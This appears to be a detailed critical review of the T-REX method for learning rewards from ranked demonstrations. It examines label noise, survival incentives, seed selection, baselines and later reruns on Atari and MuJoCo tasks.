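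Two rankings with the same accuracy can also do different amounts of harm. Suppose the nine runs are evenly spaced, with neighbours half a standard deviation of snippet return apart. About 17% of the snippet labels would then be wrong even with a correct ranking. Reversing five pairs, four of them neighbours, raises this to 21%. Moving the worst run up five places also reverses five pairs but raises it to 26%, because some of those pairs differ a lot in quality. Both rankings are 86% accurate. The 15% limit therefore applies to small misplacements, and badly misjudging one run could do more harm with the same number of wrong pairs.

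### Rankings from crowd workers

For the second test, Brown and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the PPO demonstrations for the eight Atari games. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two demonstrations side by side, and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". Each pair received six votes, and the most common answer became the training label. Brown and colleagues dropped pairs where the top answers tied or "Not Sure" won, leaving 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

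The numbers of wrong pairs below are calculated from the published accuracies. Each score is the best policy's average over 30 games, out of three policies, as in the main Atari experiment.

| Game | Pairs used | Wrong pairs | Ranking accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX with crowd rankings | T-REX with true rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 54 | 20 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
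| Breakout | 59 | 7 | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 58 | 24 | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 58 | 13 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 54 | 11 | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 58 | 14 | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 56 | 11 | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 9 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |

With the workers' labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, compared with seven with the true rankings. That is a good result given that 109 of the 456 labels across all the games (24%) were wrong, well above the error rate at which performance in Hopper began to drop. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the scores stayed within 15% of those from true rankings. Differences of that size could easily come from chance in the PPO runs, so the higher score in Breakout doesn't mean that the workers'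 labels were better than the true ones. In Seaquest, T-REX's already small lead over the best demonstration shrank from 147 points to 55.

T-REX lost its advantage in two games, Enduro and Pong. In Enduro, the score fell from 587 to almost nothing. The paper's main text gives the range of ranking accuracies as 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro's 58.6%, although the appendix table includes it. The omission makes the method look somewhat more robust than it was, since the least accurate ranking produced the worst failure.

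Brown and colleagues regard these accuracies as a worst case. The workers had not played the games they were judging, and some may have clicked at random to finish quickly. A demonstrator ranking their own games would probably do better. The Enduro labels were little better than chance. Of the 58 labels, 34 were right, while random guessing would get 29 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.

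### Why did Beam Rider succeed where Enduro failed?

Beam Rider's labels were not much more accurate than Enduro's. Both games had 34 correct pairs, while Beam Rider had 20 wrong pairs and Enduro had 24. Yet the Beam Rider policy scored 3,457, slightly more than with true rankings and 2.6 times as much as the best demonstration. Pong's labels were about 80% accurate, but its policy still did worse than the best demonstration. Label accuracy alone evidently does not predict whether T-REX will work.

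A difference in training may explain part of this. In every game except Enduro, the snippet labelled "better" never started earlier in its playthrough than the other snippet, even when the workers had ranked a poor playthrough above a good one. A network that learned to reward visible progress would therefore fit the wrong labels about as well as the right ones. In Enduro, T-REX compared whole playthroughs, so the network could learn only from the workers' votes, and 41% of the resulting labels were wrong.

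This explanation fits Breakout and Space Invaders, where progress is easy to see. It also fits Pong, where an early rally looks much like a late one once the score is hidden, so the timing rule helps little. Beam Rider is a less clear case, because the masks hid its main displays of progress. The policy may also have scored well largely by staying alive.

The 20 errors in Beam Rider may also have mostly involved games of similar quality, while those in Enduro may have been more serious. The published figures don't show which pairs the workers got wrong. Training T-REX on Beam Rider with the demonstrations in random order, but with the same timing rule, would help more than further analysis of the labels. If the policy still scored around 3,400, the ranking could not have contributed much. Brown and colleagues report no such control, but their comparison already suggests that the ranking mattered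 little, since correcting 20 labels and restoring the 12 missing ones did not improve the score.

### Ranking demonstrations by age

In the third test, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by when they were produced, without judging their quality. They used MuJoCo runs from the PPO agent's training and assumed that later runs were better. (D-REX later ranked demonstrations by the amount of noise in a policy's actions instead.) The table gives mean distances, with standard deviations in brackets for T-REX.

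| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | T-REX with ranking by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 (1.89) | 51.39 (4.52) |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 (10.96) | 54.90 (2.29) |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 (3.84) | 154.67 (57.43) |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 (3.21) | 10.66 (3.76) |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 (1.68) | 11.41 (0.56) |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 (0.37) | 11.17 (0.60) |
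| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 (2.86) | 5.55 (5.86) |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 (2.50) | 1.28 (0.28) |

T-REX again beat the best demonstration in every test except Ant's second stage. HalfCheetah results were about as good as before, but they varied far more in stage 3, where the average was 155 metres with a standard deviation of 57. PPO trained on the real reward covers 199 metres, so most of the stage 3 policies probably ran very well and at least one did badly. Hopper's distance fell by about 30% in stages 1 and 3.

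The paper states that T-REX, trained on demonstrations ranked by age, outperformed BCO and GAIL everywhere except in Ant's second stage. By the paper's own figures, GAIL also did better in Hopper's third stage, where it reached 12.6 metres and T-REX reached 11.2. In Ant's second stage, T-REX covered 1.3 metres, about 2% of the best demonstration's distance and less than the best run in the much poorer stage 1 set. T-REX had also failed there with the true ranking, so ranking errors were probably not the main cause.

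These results are encouraging for anyone who can record a learner improving, but the experiment still used the true reward to select runs. Brown and colleagues reused sets containing the agent's worst runs by true return at each stage, which someone without access to the reward could not have selected. This selection may even have made the task harder, because an unusually bad run from late in training would be included for its low return and then ranked near the top because it came late.

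Brown and colleagues don't report how many pairs were in the wrong order when ranked by age, so this test can't be compared directly with the swap experiment. If an agent's performance goes up and down from one checkpoint to the next, most of the errors would be between neighbours, which the Hopper test suggests are tolerable. A long slump in training would be worse, because a group of poor runs would then outrank better ones.

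### Random errors and systematic errors

Whether more data can repair a faulty ranking depends on what caused the errors. If judges make each mistake independently, correct labels eventually outnumber wrong ones. Suppose each judgement has a 40% chance of being wrong. With 36 judgements, one for each pair of nine demonstrations, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones a little less than one time in ten. With 780 independent judgements, as many as there are pairs in Ant's second stage, this almost never happens, because it would take more than 390 errors and the expected number is 312, with a standard deviation of about 14.

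In T-REX, however, cutting more snippets from a misranked pair of demonstrations does not help, because the snippets are all ranked in the same wrong order. Someone has to judge the pair again or add new demonstrations to average out the mistake.

Systematic errors do not average out even then. Suppose the people judging the corridor robot mistake vigorous leg movement for speed. With a million of their judgements, the network would learn a very precise reward for moving the legs, and a policy trained on that reward might kick on the spot. Testing the reward on more judgements from the same people would not reveal the problem, because the reward would predict those judgements well.

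The way a ranking is collected can also turn one random error into several. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a method that inserts each new run into a sorted list and infers its order relative to every other run from its position, so the judge does not have to compare every pair. But one wrong answer early in the search can put an excellent run in the lower half of the list, which reverses its order relative to every run wrongly placed above it. Chen and colleagues name sensitivity to noisy preferences as a potential limitation. Judging all 66 pairs separately, as the crowd workers did, confines each mistake to one pair. Separate votes can contradict each other, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but no reward can satisfy all three, so such errors partly cancel out. A single faulty ranking, however,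 is always consistent, so a flexible network can fit it perfectly.

Some of the crowd workers' errors may have been systematic. If they had guessed on every Enduro pair, six votes would have split three to three about 31% of the time, producing around 20 ties. Brown and colleagues dropped only 8 of the 66 pairs, counting both ties and "Not Sure" results. This is only a rough check, because "Not Sure" votes make ties between the two games less likely. Still, the workers seem to have agreed with each other more than they would have by guessing, but with the score hardly more than chance. They may have judged something other than the number of cars passed, such as how fast the car appeared to go.

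*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), a later paper on learning from stored data, contains a stronger sign of systematic error. Human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of comparisons on one simulated robot-hand task and 55% on another. Inattentive judges would be wrong about half the time, so a rate of 60% suggests that people consistently preferred something the reward did not measure. The paper treats the disagreement as noise, but the labels might equally be a better description of what people wanted than the designer's reward, in which case the disagreement would be useful information.

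A bias that leaves the order unchanged does not harm T-REX. A judge who is too generous to every run would produce the same ranking as a stricter one. Even a method that uses graded ratings can tolerate some bias of this kind. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models for language models and found that systematic miscalibration of the ratings made no meaningful difference, while replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones moderately reduced performance.

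### Later experiments with wrong labels

Tien and colleagues included label errors in their 2022 study of misleading rewards, and their results were less reassuring than those for Hopper. They simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- one who was more likely to err when two runs were close in quality
- one who gave less weight to the earlier parts of a run
- one who skipped pairs in which both runs were poor
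- one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the comparison

Policies became much worse, even though the learned rewards still ordered test comparisons accurately. The judge who erred on close pairs mislabelled less than 3% of the data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 made the results worse, although the error rate stayed about the same. This casts doubt on the idea that enough data will average out random mistakes.

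The EPIC measure, which is zero when two rewards are equivalent, gives some idea of what went wrong in the feeding task. On the states in the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies visited, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so the noise made the reward less accurate outside the demonstrations, where T-REX also needs it to work. However, these tasks were already prone to misleading correlations, and Tien and colleagues found that noise and irrelevant input features did more harm together. Their results show that small errors can be serious in such tasks, but don't establish a general limit.

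Other experiments support the averaging argument, at least with far more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels had random errors, but the learning trend found with perfect labels persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes additional samples. T-REX has only 66 pairs of Atari demonstrations, so it can't rely on a large sample to average out errors.

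The kind of comparison that judges get wrong also matters. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes a judge who is unreliable only on close comparisons from one who flips easy and hard ones alike. The second kind of judge produces labels that no reward function can explain. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several patterns of error at the same overall error rates. They used PEBBLE, which has the same Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX but keeps collecting comparisons while the policy trains. The table shows average returns over five runs with random errors and with errors linked to differences in the force at the robot's joints.

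| Wrong labels | Walker, random errors | Walker, force-linked errors | HalfCheetah, random errors | HalfCheetah, force-linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 789 | 635 | 600 |
| 20% | 563 | 681 | 584 | 534 |
| 30% | 535 | 209 | 466 | 307 |
| 40% | 127 | 88 | 234 | 135 |

Force-linked errors did more harm than random ones in 7 of these 8 comparisons, which is consistent with the argument about systematic error. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the pattern was less regular in other tasks. By contrast, when Li and colleagues concentrated the errors on pairs that were similar and hard for the reward network to separate, PEBBLE did better than with random errors in 8 of 12 cases.

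They also found an extreme case in CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. A small AI vision-language model compared pairs of images to judge which showed the better-balanced pole, and was wrong 45.8% of the time. The agent still learned, with a return of −201, but with random errors at the same rate it failed completely, with a return of −2,237. Li and colleagues explain that the model's mistakes mostly involved nearly identical images, so the reward remained correct about clearly good and clearly bad positions. This resembles the Hopper test, where swapping neighbours left most of the important comparisons intact. A ranking with 63% accuracy, like Beam Rider's, could therefore in principle be good enough.

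Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of T-REX. Their method, *TROFI*, learns a reward with T-REX's loss and then trains a policy entirely on stored data. They randomly swapped the positions of 20% of the ranked runs. If these runs traded places with one another at random, about 13% of all pairs would have been in the wrong order, including some between very good and very bad runs. The HalfCheetah score fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

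In a 3D video game, the score fell from 34.5 to 33.8, but this is weak evidence about the effect of noisy rankings because the same training method reached 33.1 with a constant reward. The HalfCheetah result is more informative, since a constant reward gave only 40.0 there. However, TROFI's training also encourages the policy to copy the actions in the data. This keeps the policy near familiar situations and probably hides some of the errors that a T-REX policy would exploit.

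Studies differ on how much error is harmful. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that methods based on the Bradley–Terry model deteriorate once more than 10% of labels are wrong, and reports that some competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as the error rate rose from 0 to 20%. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a slight increase in noise had no effect on performance in a small grid-world task. Performance fell when the noise doubled, a change that would reduce a judge's accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%.

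The task probably accounts for much of this variation. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes HalfCheetah as generally robust to noise. Tien and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward network receives directly as an input, so a few correct comparisons between fast and slow runs may be enough to identify that reward. Hopper's reward also depends mostly on moving forward, so its tolerance for 15% wrong pairs may not carry over to tasks where good performance depends on several things.

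## Could something other than the learned reward explain the scores?

A policy can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned from the ranking. In many Atari games, an agent that stays alive longer has more chances to score. Brown and colleagues also reported only the best of three training runs for each Atari game and adjusted parts of the experiment game by game.

### Rewards for staying alive

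On Atari, T-REX's sigmoid keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so the agent receives a positive reward at every time step, however badly it plays, until the game ends. Even a reward network with random weights would therefore give the agent an incentive to survive.

This incentive can outweigh whatever the network learned. Suppose the reward is 0.4 on the dullest screens and 0.6 on the best ones, with γ = 0.99. An agent that stays on dull screens forever has a discounted return of 0.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 40. An agent that stays on the best screens for 100 steps and then dies gets 0.6 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 38, so avoiding danger yields a higher return than playing well. If the rewards were 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the returns would be 10 and 57, and playing well would yield far more. The ranking loss does little to determine which case applies, because adding a constant to every reward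 doesn't change the loss.

### The live-long baseline

Brown and colleagues raised this concern in the D-REX paper, where they used the same sigmoid, and tested it with the live-long baseline, the PPO agent that earned +1 per time step. The T-REX paper has no such test, so the table below compares scores from the two papers. The scores are reasonably comparable because both papers used the same PPO code with default settings, trained for 50 million frames and reported the best of three seeds.

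| Game | Best T-REX demonstration | Live-long baseline | T-REX | T-REX relative to live-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,583.5 | 3,335.7 | 0.6 times |
| Breakout | 32 | 68.9 | 221.3 | 3.2 times |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 586.8 | – |
| Pong | −6 | −5.3 | −2.0 | 3.3 points better |
| Q*bert | 800 | 17,073.8 | 32,345.8 | 1.9 times |
| Seaquest | 600 | 1 | 747.3 | 747 times |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 624 | 1,032.5 | 1.7 times |

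The live-long agent beat the best demonstration given to T-REX in five of these seven games, although its lead was tiny in Pong and Space Invaders. In those five games, beating the best demonstration is weak evidence that the network learned anything from the ranking.

In Beam Rider, the live-long agent scored 67% more than T-REX, so the ranking may have contributed nothing. That would explain why T-REX did just as well there when 37% of the crowd workers' labels were wrong. In Q*bert, the live-long agent scored about half as much as T-REX, and the loophole with Coily could account for the difference. The live-long agent also scored well below T-REX in Breakout, and below it by a smaller margin in Space Invaders.

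Survival can't explain the scores in Enduro or Seaquest. Brown and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can make these games last indefinitely by doing nothing. This fits Seaquest, where an idle policy in the Bayesian REX experiments survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. The same PPO algorithm found a nearly scoreless way to survive when paid +1 per step but learned to play when trained on T-REX's reward, so that reward must have favoured activity. (In a later experiment, however, a policy trained on the average of five T-REX networks scored 0 in Seaquest.)

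A reward of +1 per step is a poor explanation for T-REX's score of 587 in Enduro. An idle car's game lasted 3,322 steps. Brown and colleagues found that games lasted just as long for PPO policies that averaged 7 and 26 points, and only 2% longer for one that averaged 145. The total reward would therefore barely change as a weak driver improved. T-REX's demonstrations all scored 84 or less, so they probably had nearly equal lengths too, and the network could not have ranked them by duration. T-REX's score is good evidence that its learned reward captured something about driving.

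The live-long scores also depend on which survival strategy PPO finds. An agent can survive until the emulator times out and score 0 by idling in Beam Rider or by never launching the ball in Breakout. PPO starts with random actions, which fire shots and launch balls, and it evidently learned to survive by playing, but another seed might have learned to idle.

### Long games and high predicted returns

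Game length also makes the extrapolation plots harder to interpret. Predicted return is a sum over a whole game, so if most of the network's rewards are positive, longer games tend to have higher predicted returns whatever happens in them. Better players usually last longer.

Score and game length were closely related in the Bayesian REX experiments. For each of five games, Brown and colleagues saved four PPO policies from different stages of training and recorded their average scores and game lengths. Across the four policies, the correlation between score and length is at least 0.98 in Beam Rider, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and 0.82 in Enduro. T-REX appeared to extrapolate well in these same five games. The correlations are rough because each uses only four policies, but a reward that merely counted time steps could have produced plots that looked nearly as good.

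Brown and colleagues also tested Bayesian REX on several deliberate styles of human play in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored 0 but lasted 938 steps, and had a predicted return of 83.0. That was higher than the 56.2 predicted for a player who shot only the aliens in alternate columns and scored 315 in 728 steps. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring styles had the three highest predicted returns, so the reward did contain information about good play that differences in length had obscured. The T-REX paper doesn't report an equal-length check on Atari.

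A policy that does nothing can get a higher predicted return than one that plays the game. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an early version of Bayesian REX, Brown and Niekum (2019) tested a Breakout policy that never launched the ball. It scored nothing, but its mean predicted return was 6,256, compared with 21.5 for a PPO policy that averaged 44 points. In the later version, the idle policy had a higher mean predicted return than all four PPO policies in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, but a lower one than all four in Enduro and Space Invaders. Both versions used rewards related to T-REX's, not T-REX's own. The early version learned new weights for features taken from T-REX's trained networks, while the later one learned its features partly from other tasks, such as predicting the demonstrator's actions. When Brown and colleagues trained five new T-REX networks and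 averaged their predictions, the idle policy ranked last in all five games.

That last result offers limited reassurance, because the predictions were evidently the networks' raw outputs, and applying a sigmoid can turn a reward that penalises idleness into one that favours it. In Breakout, the idle policy's predicted return was 39,338 lower than that of the weakest PPO policy, whose game lasted about 200 steps. If rewards were between 0 and 1, the gap could be at most about 200. Spread over the idle policy's 99,994 steps, the deficit is about −0.4 per step. A sigmoid turns −0.4 into about +0.4, so the idle policy would collect about 40,000 in total, ignoring discounting. The best of the four PPO policies lasted about 1,021 steps, so it could collect at most about 1,021.

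### The best of three seeds

Brown and colleagues averaged each Atari policy's score over 30 games, which evens out much of the luck in those games but not the luck in training. The T-REX paper gives no reason for reporting the best seed. The D-REX paper, which does the same, cites the variability of PPO. That variability is a good reason to train several policies, but it also makes the best one less representative. Choosing the best policy also required the true score, which a real user would not have.

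A short calculation shows how much this selection adds on average. Suppose that scores from different seeds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and its average size is 2σ/√π. Three scores form three pairs, and the two smaller differences add up to the largest, so the three differences together equal twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap is therefore 3σ/√π on average. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the highest score lies half the gap above the mean:

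E[best of three] = μ + 3σ / (2√π) ≈ μ + 0.85σ.

Brown and colleagues don't report σ for Atari. The table shows how large σ would have to be for the average T-REX policy to do no better than the best demonstration.

| Game | T-REX's lead over the best demonstration | σ that would erase the lead | That σ as a share of T-REX's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,004 | 2,368 | 71% |
| Breakout | 189 | 224 | 101% |
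| Enduro | 503 | 594 | 101% |
| Pong | 4 | 4.7 | – |
| Q*bert | 31,546 | 37,276 | 115% |
| Seaquest | 147 | 174 | 23% |
| Space Invaders | 433 | 511 | 49% |

Selection could plausibly explain the leads in Seaquest and Pong, but not easily those in Breakout, Enduro or Q*bert. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming a normal distribution, because even if the two unreported policies had scored zero, the three-seed averages would be 74 in Breakout, 196 in Enduro and 10,782 in Q*bert, each above the best demonstration in that game.

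In the T-REX experiments on Space Invaders, the best of three seeds scored 1,033 with true rankings, 1,005 with crowd workers' rankings and 1,092 with novices' demonstrations. These results span 87 points, whereas three such results would typically span about 650 if σ were 511. The seeds' scores probably varied much less than a σ of 511 implies, so choosing the best seed is unlikely to account for the whole lead.

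The normal distribution is only a rough guide. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one algorithm 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. In most games, the scores were skewed, had occasional extreme values or formed several clusters, as in Hero, where one lucky seed could score far above a typical one.

Reporting a maximum score can reverse a comparison between methods. The algorithm CURL had appeared to outperform an older one, DER, but CURL's reported score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL. They also argue that if a user trains several policies and keeps the best, that whole procedure is the method being tested and needs repeating. By this standard, T-REX's main Atari results amount to one trial per game.

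Agarwal and colleagues found that three to five runs are too few for a reliable confidence interval on a single game's average score, and 20 to 30 are needed. Their experiments used much shorter training than T-REX's, so the exact number may not apply to T-REX. Three runs can still support a conclusion about an effect as large as Enduro's sevenfold gain, but not much of one about Seaquest, where the best of the three policies beat the best demonstration by a quarter.

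Picking the best of three seeds matters less in the comparison with the live-long baseline, which was chosen the same way. It does not affect the MuJoCo results, which are averages over five PPO runs. It also does not explain the failures, since the policies Brown and colleagues left out did no better than those they reported.

### Choices made for individual games

The masks varied from game to game, but they probably didn't inflate the scores, since they hid useful information from the reward network. In Enduro, however, they left the odometer visible, and attention maps by Brown and colleagues show that it had some influence on the predicted reward. The network may therefore have ranked the demonstrations partly by the odometer reading. That would still be a learned reward, and a useful one for racing, but less impressive than one learned from the road and the other cars.

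The timing of the demonstrations could have affected the results more, because it set the score that T-REX had to beat. The PPO policies saved for Bayesian REX indicate how much the timing mattered:

| Game | PPO updates | PPO's average score | Best T-REX demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,450 | 2,587 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 1,450 | 41 | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 4,875 | 200 | 84 | 586.8 |
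| Seaquest | 325 | 827 | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 1,450 | 598 | 600 | 1,032.5 |

Checkpoints were usually 50 updates apart, so the 12 demonstrations run to about update 600. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders, T-REX scored higher than PPO's average after more than twice as many updates, so somewhat later demonstrations would probably not have changed the outcome. The same is true of Enduro, where the last demonstration came from about update 3,650. In Seaquest, PPO learned so quickly that Brown and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5 updates. With the usual spacing, the best demonstration would probably have scored above 800, more than T-REX scored. T-REX might have learned a better policy from those demonstrations, but its success in Seaquest may depend on the shorter spacing.

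After seeing results, Brown and colleagues also settled on a rule for when snippets start and on using whole games in Enduro. They could judge these changes by the true score. A user without that score would have to watch the policy play, which would be enough to notice that the Enduro car never overtakes, but not to choose between two fairly good training recipes.

Another concern is that PPO both produced the demonstrations and optimised the learned reward, so the demonstrations followed a path of improvement that PPO was known to be able to follow. A reward that was higher for behaviour from later in PPO's training might guide another PPO agent along the same path but work poorly with other demonstrators or learning algorithms.

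The experiments with human novices partly address this. In Space Invaders, T-REX did as well with their demonstrations as with PPO's. The other two successes with novices are less informative, because rewarding survival can lead to a high score in Q*bert, and random play does almost as well as T-REX in Video Pinball. D-REX provides some further evidence. It ranked runs from a cloned policy with different amounts of noise, and it beat its best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. But its original demonstrations also came from PPO, and PPO optimised the reward in all of these experiments. Neither paper tests another reinforcement learning algorithm.

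### How fair were the imitation baselines?

GAIL scored almost nothing in most of the Atari games, even in Breakout, one of the two games Brown and colleagues used to tune its settings. The D-REX paper includes new results from the same group for GAIL and for behavioural cloning trained on the demonstrator's recorded actions.

| Game | Best T-REX demonstration | Average D-REX demonstration | GAIL, T-REX paper | GAIL, D-REX paper | Cloning, D-REX paper | T-REX |
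|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 1,524 | 355.5 | 1,778 | 1,268.6 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 34.5 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 29.8 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 85.5 | 0.28 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 586.8 |
| Pong | −6 | 3.7 | −21 | −3.4 | 8.6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 770 | 0 | 737.5 | 1,013.8 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 524 | 0 | 554 | 530 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 538.5 | 370.2 | 364.8 | 426.5 | 1,032.5 |

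In the T-REX experiments, GAIL learned from ten games played by the policy that produced the best demonstration. Except in Pong, that demonstration scored about as much as the average D-REX demonstration, so the quality of the data was probably similar in both papers. GAIL still did far better in the D-REX paper in Beam Rider, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. Its near-zero scores in the T-REX paper therefore reflect the implementation or tuning more than imitation learning itself. T-REX also scored higher than the D-REX paper's GAIL in all seven games, but its lead in Seaquest and Pong was much smaller than in the T-REX paper.

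BCO probably scored low for a different reason, mainly because it had to infer the demonstrators' actions. It learned to do this from 20,000 steps of random play, which probably included few situations from later in a game. Cloning with recorded actions supports this explanation, since it came close to the average demonstration in most games. T-REX did not have the actions either, so BCO is a fair comparison on that point. Cloning with recorded actions scored higher than T-REX in Pong, but it was also given better demonstrations of that game than T-REX was.

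### Which results survive?

T-REX's most convincing Atari successes are in Enduro and Breakout. The live-long agent scored zero in Enduro and less than a third of T-REX's score in Breakout. In both games, T-REX's average over three seeds would still exceed the best demonstration's score if two of the seeds had scored zero. Enduro has two drawbacks, a special training recipe and a visible odometer, but neither gives the agent the true score.

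The Space Invaders result is also credible, though T-REX's lead over the live-long baseline is smaller there. Its best-of-three scores on the game were similar in three experiments, including one with human demonstrations. The Seaquest result is doubtful because T-REX's small lead could come from the choice of seed or the timing of the demonstrations. In Beam Rider, Pong and Q*bert, the scores are real, but a reward for staying alive is enough to beat the best demonstration.

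Among the simulated robots, HalfCheetah provides the best evidence that the learned reward explains the scores, because its episodes all have the same length, its reward did not pass through a sigmoid, and its distances are averages over several policies. Hopper's gains are also hard to attribute to survival alone, since a robot that only needed to stay upright could stand still. But for both robots, the demonstrations and the final policies came from PPO, and there were no human demonstrations to test whether that mattered.

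## What did later reruns and reimplementations find?

Later experiments usually reproduced T-REX's main result, that a policy trained on the learned reward outscored the best demonstration, but the size of the gain was much less consistent. With the same 12 demonstrations of Beam Rider, different versions of the reward led to scores between 144 and 7,243.

In a full replication, researchers who had no part in T-REX would run the original method on the original demonstrations with new seeds. The study that comes closest kept the demonstrations and the code, but two of T-REX's inventors were among its authors. Other groups applied T-REX's loss to new demonstrations. Some papers only copy the 2019 scores, which adds no evidence about T-REX.

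### Five new networks on the old demonstrations

In an appendix to the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues retrained T-REX on five games. They recreated the demonstrations from the saved PPO checkpoints and used the original code to train five reward networks, each with different starting weights and snippets. They wanted to compare ways of measuring uncertainty, so they trained one policy on the five networks together instead of one per network.

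| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, 2019 | Five T-REX networks, 2020 | Standard deviation over 30 games, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,925.0 | 2,097.9 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.7 | 136.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 281.5 | 95.2 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,164.8 | 546.3 |

The policy beat the best demonstration in four of the five games, compared with all five in 2019. The Breakout and Space Invaders scores were close to the originals. The Enduro score fell by half, to 281.5, which is still more than three times the best demonstration. Luck within the 30 test games would shift the average by only about 17 points, so it can't explain that fall. The 2019 figure was the best of three seeds, and the appendix doesn't give its number of seeds, so part of the difference may come from picking the best seed.

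Seaquest had the smallest relative gain of the five games in 2019, and that gain disappeared in the rerun. This is a more direct reason to doubt the 2019 result than the earlier concerns about the choice of seed and the timing of the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues also used the five networks to predict returns for five policies of known quality. Four of the policies came from different stages of PPO training on the true score, and the fifth came from Bayesian REX. They shifted the predictions so that the weakest policy's predicted return was 0.

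| Game | True scores of the five policies | Average predicted returns |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 454; 775; 1,792; 2,665; 5,737 | 0; 76; 201; 282; 957 |
| Enduro | 9; 23; 146; 214; 497 | 0; 24; 485; 1,081; 3,409 |
| Space Invaders | 159; 425; 553; 592; 1,144 | 0; 257; 447; 443; 1,106 |
| Breakout | 2; 16; 25; 43; 389 | 0; −306; −241; −58; −5,390 |
| Seaquest | 321; 827; 863; 884; 722 | 0; −425; −337; −386; −1,013 |

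In Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders, the predictions rise with the true scores well past the best demonstration, as they did in the original extrapolation plots. In Breakout and Seaquest, the weakest policy has the highest predicted return. The 2019 paper reported accurate extrapolation in all five games, but this result held up in only three. However, the averages are a crude test because each network has its own arbitrary scale, so one bad network with large outputs could outweigh four good ones.

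The Seaquest predictions may also explain why the policy scored nothing. Compared with the weakest policy, the other PPO policies lost about 0.3 or 0.4 of predicted reward for every extra step they survived. If PPO received the raw outputs, it may have done best by ending the game quickly. If the outputs first went through T-REX's sigmoid, surviving longer would have earned more reward, but a policy that did nothing lost only about 0.2 per extra step, so idling would have earned more than playing. The paper doesn't describe what the agent did, and neither behaviour would earn points.

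Breakout is harder to explain, since the policy scored 254 after training on a reward that ranked a 389-point policy last. Predicted return sums the reward over a whole game, which was about 13,800 steps for the 389-point policy. PPO, however, discounts later rewards, and with γ = 0.99 it responds mainly to differences over the next hundred steps or so. A reward could therefore encourage the agent to hit the next brick and still give long games a low total.

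### The same rankings in Bayesian REX

Bayesian REX samples many reward functions that fit the ranking, each a different weighting of about 64 learned features. PPO can train a policy on the average of the sampled rewards or on the most probable one.

The 2019 version, by Brown and Niekum, changed T-REX least. It kept the features of T-REX's trained networks and replaced only the final weights. The 2020 version, by Brown and colleagues, trained new features with T-REX's ranking loss plus four other tasks. As a check, they also trained features with the ranking loss alone. Neither version used the sigmoid.

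Each cell in the last three columns below gives two scores, one for the average reward and one for the most probable reward. The 2020 paper's main text and appendix label these scores in opposite orders, so it is uncertain which score is which in the 2020 columns.

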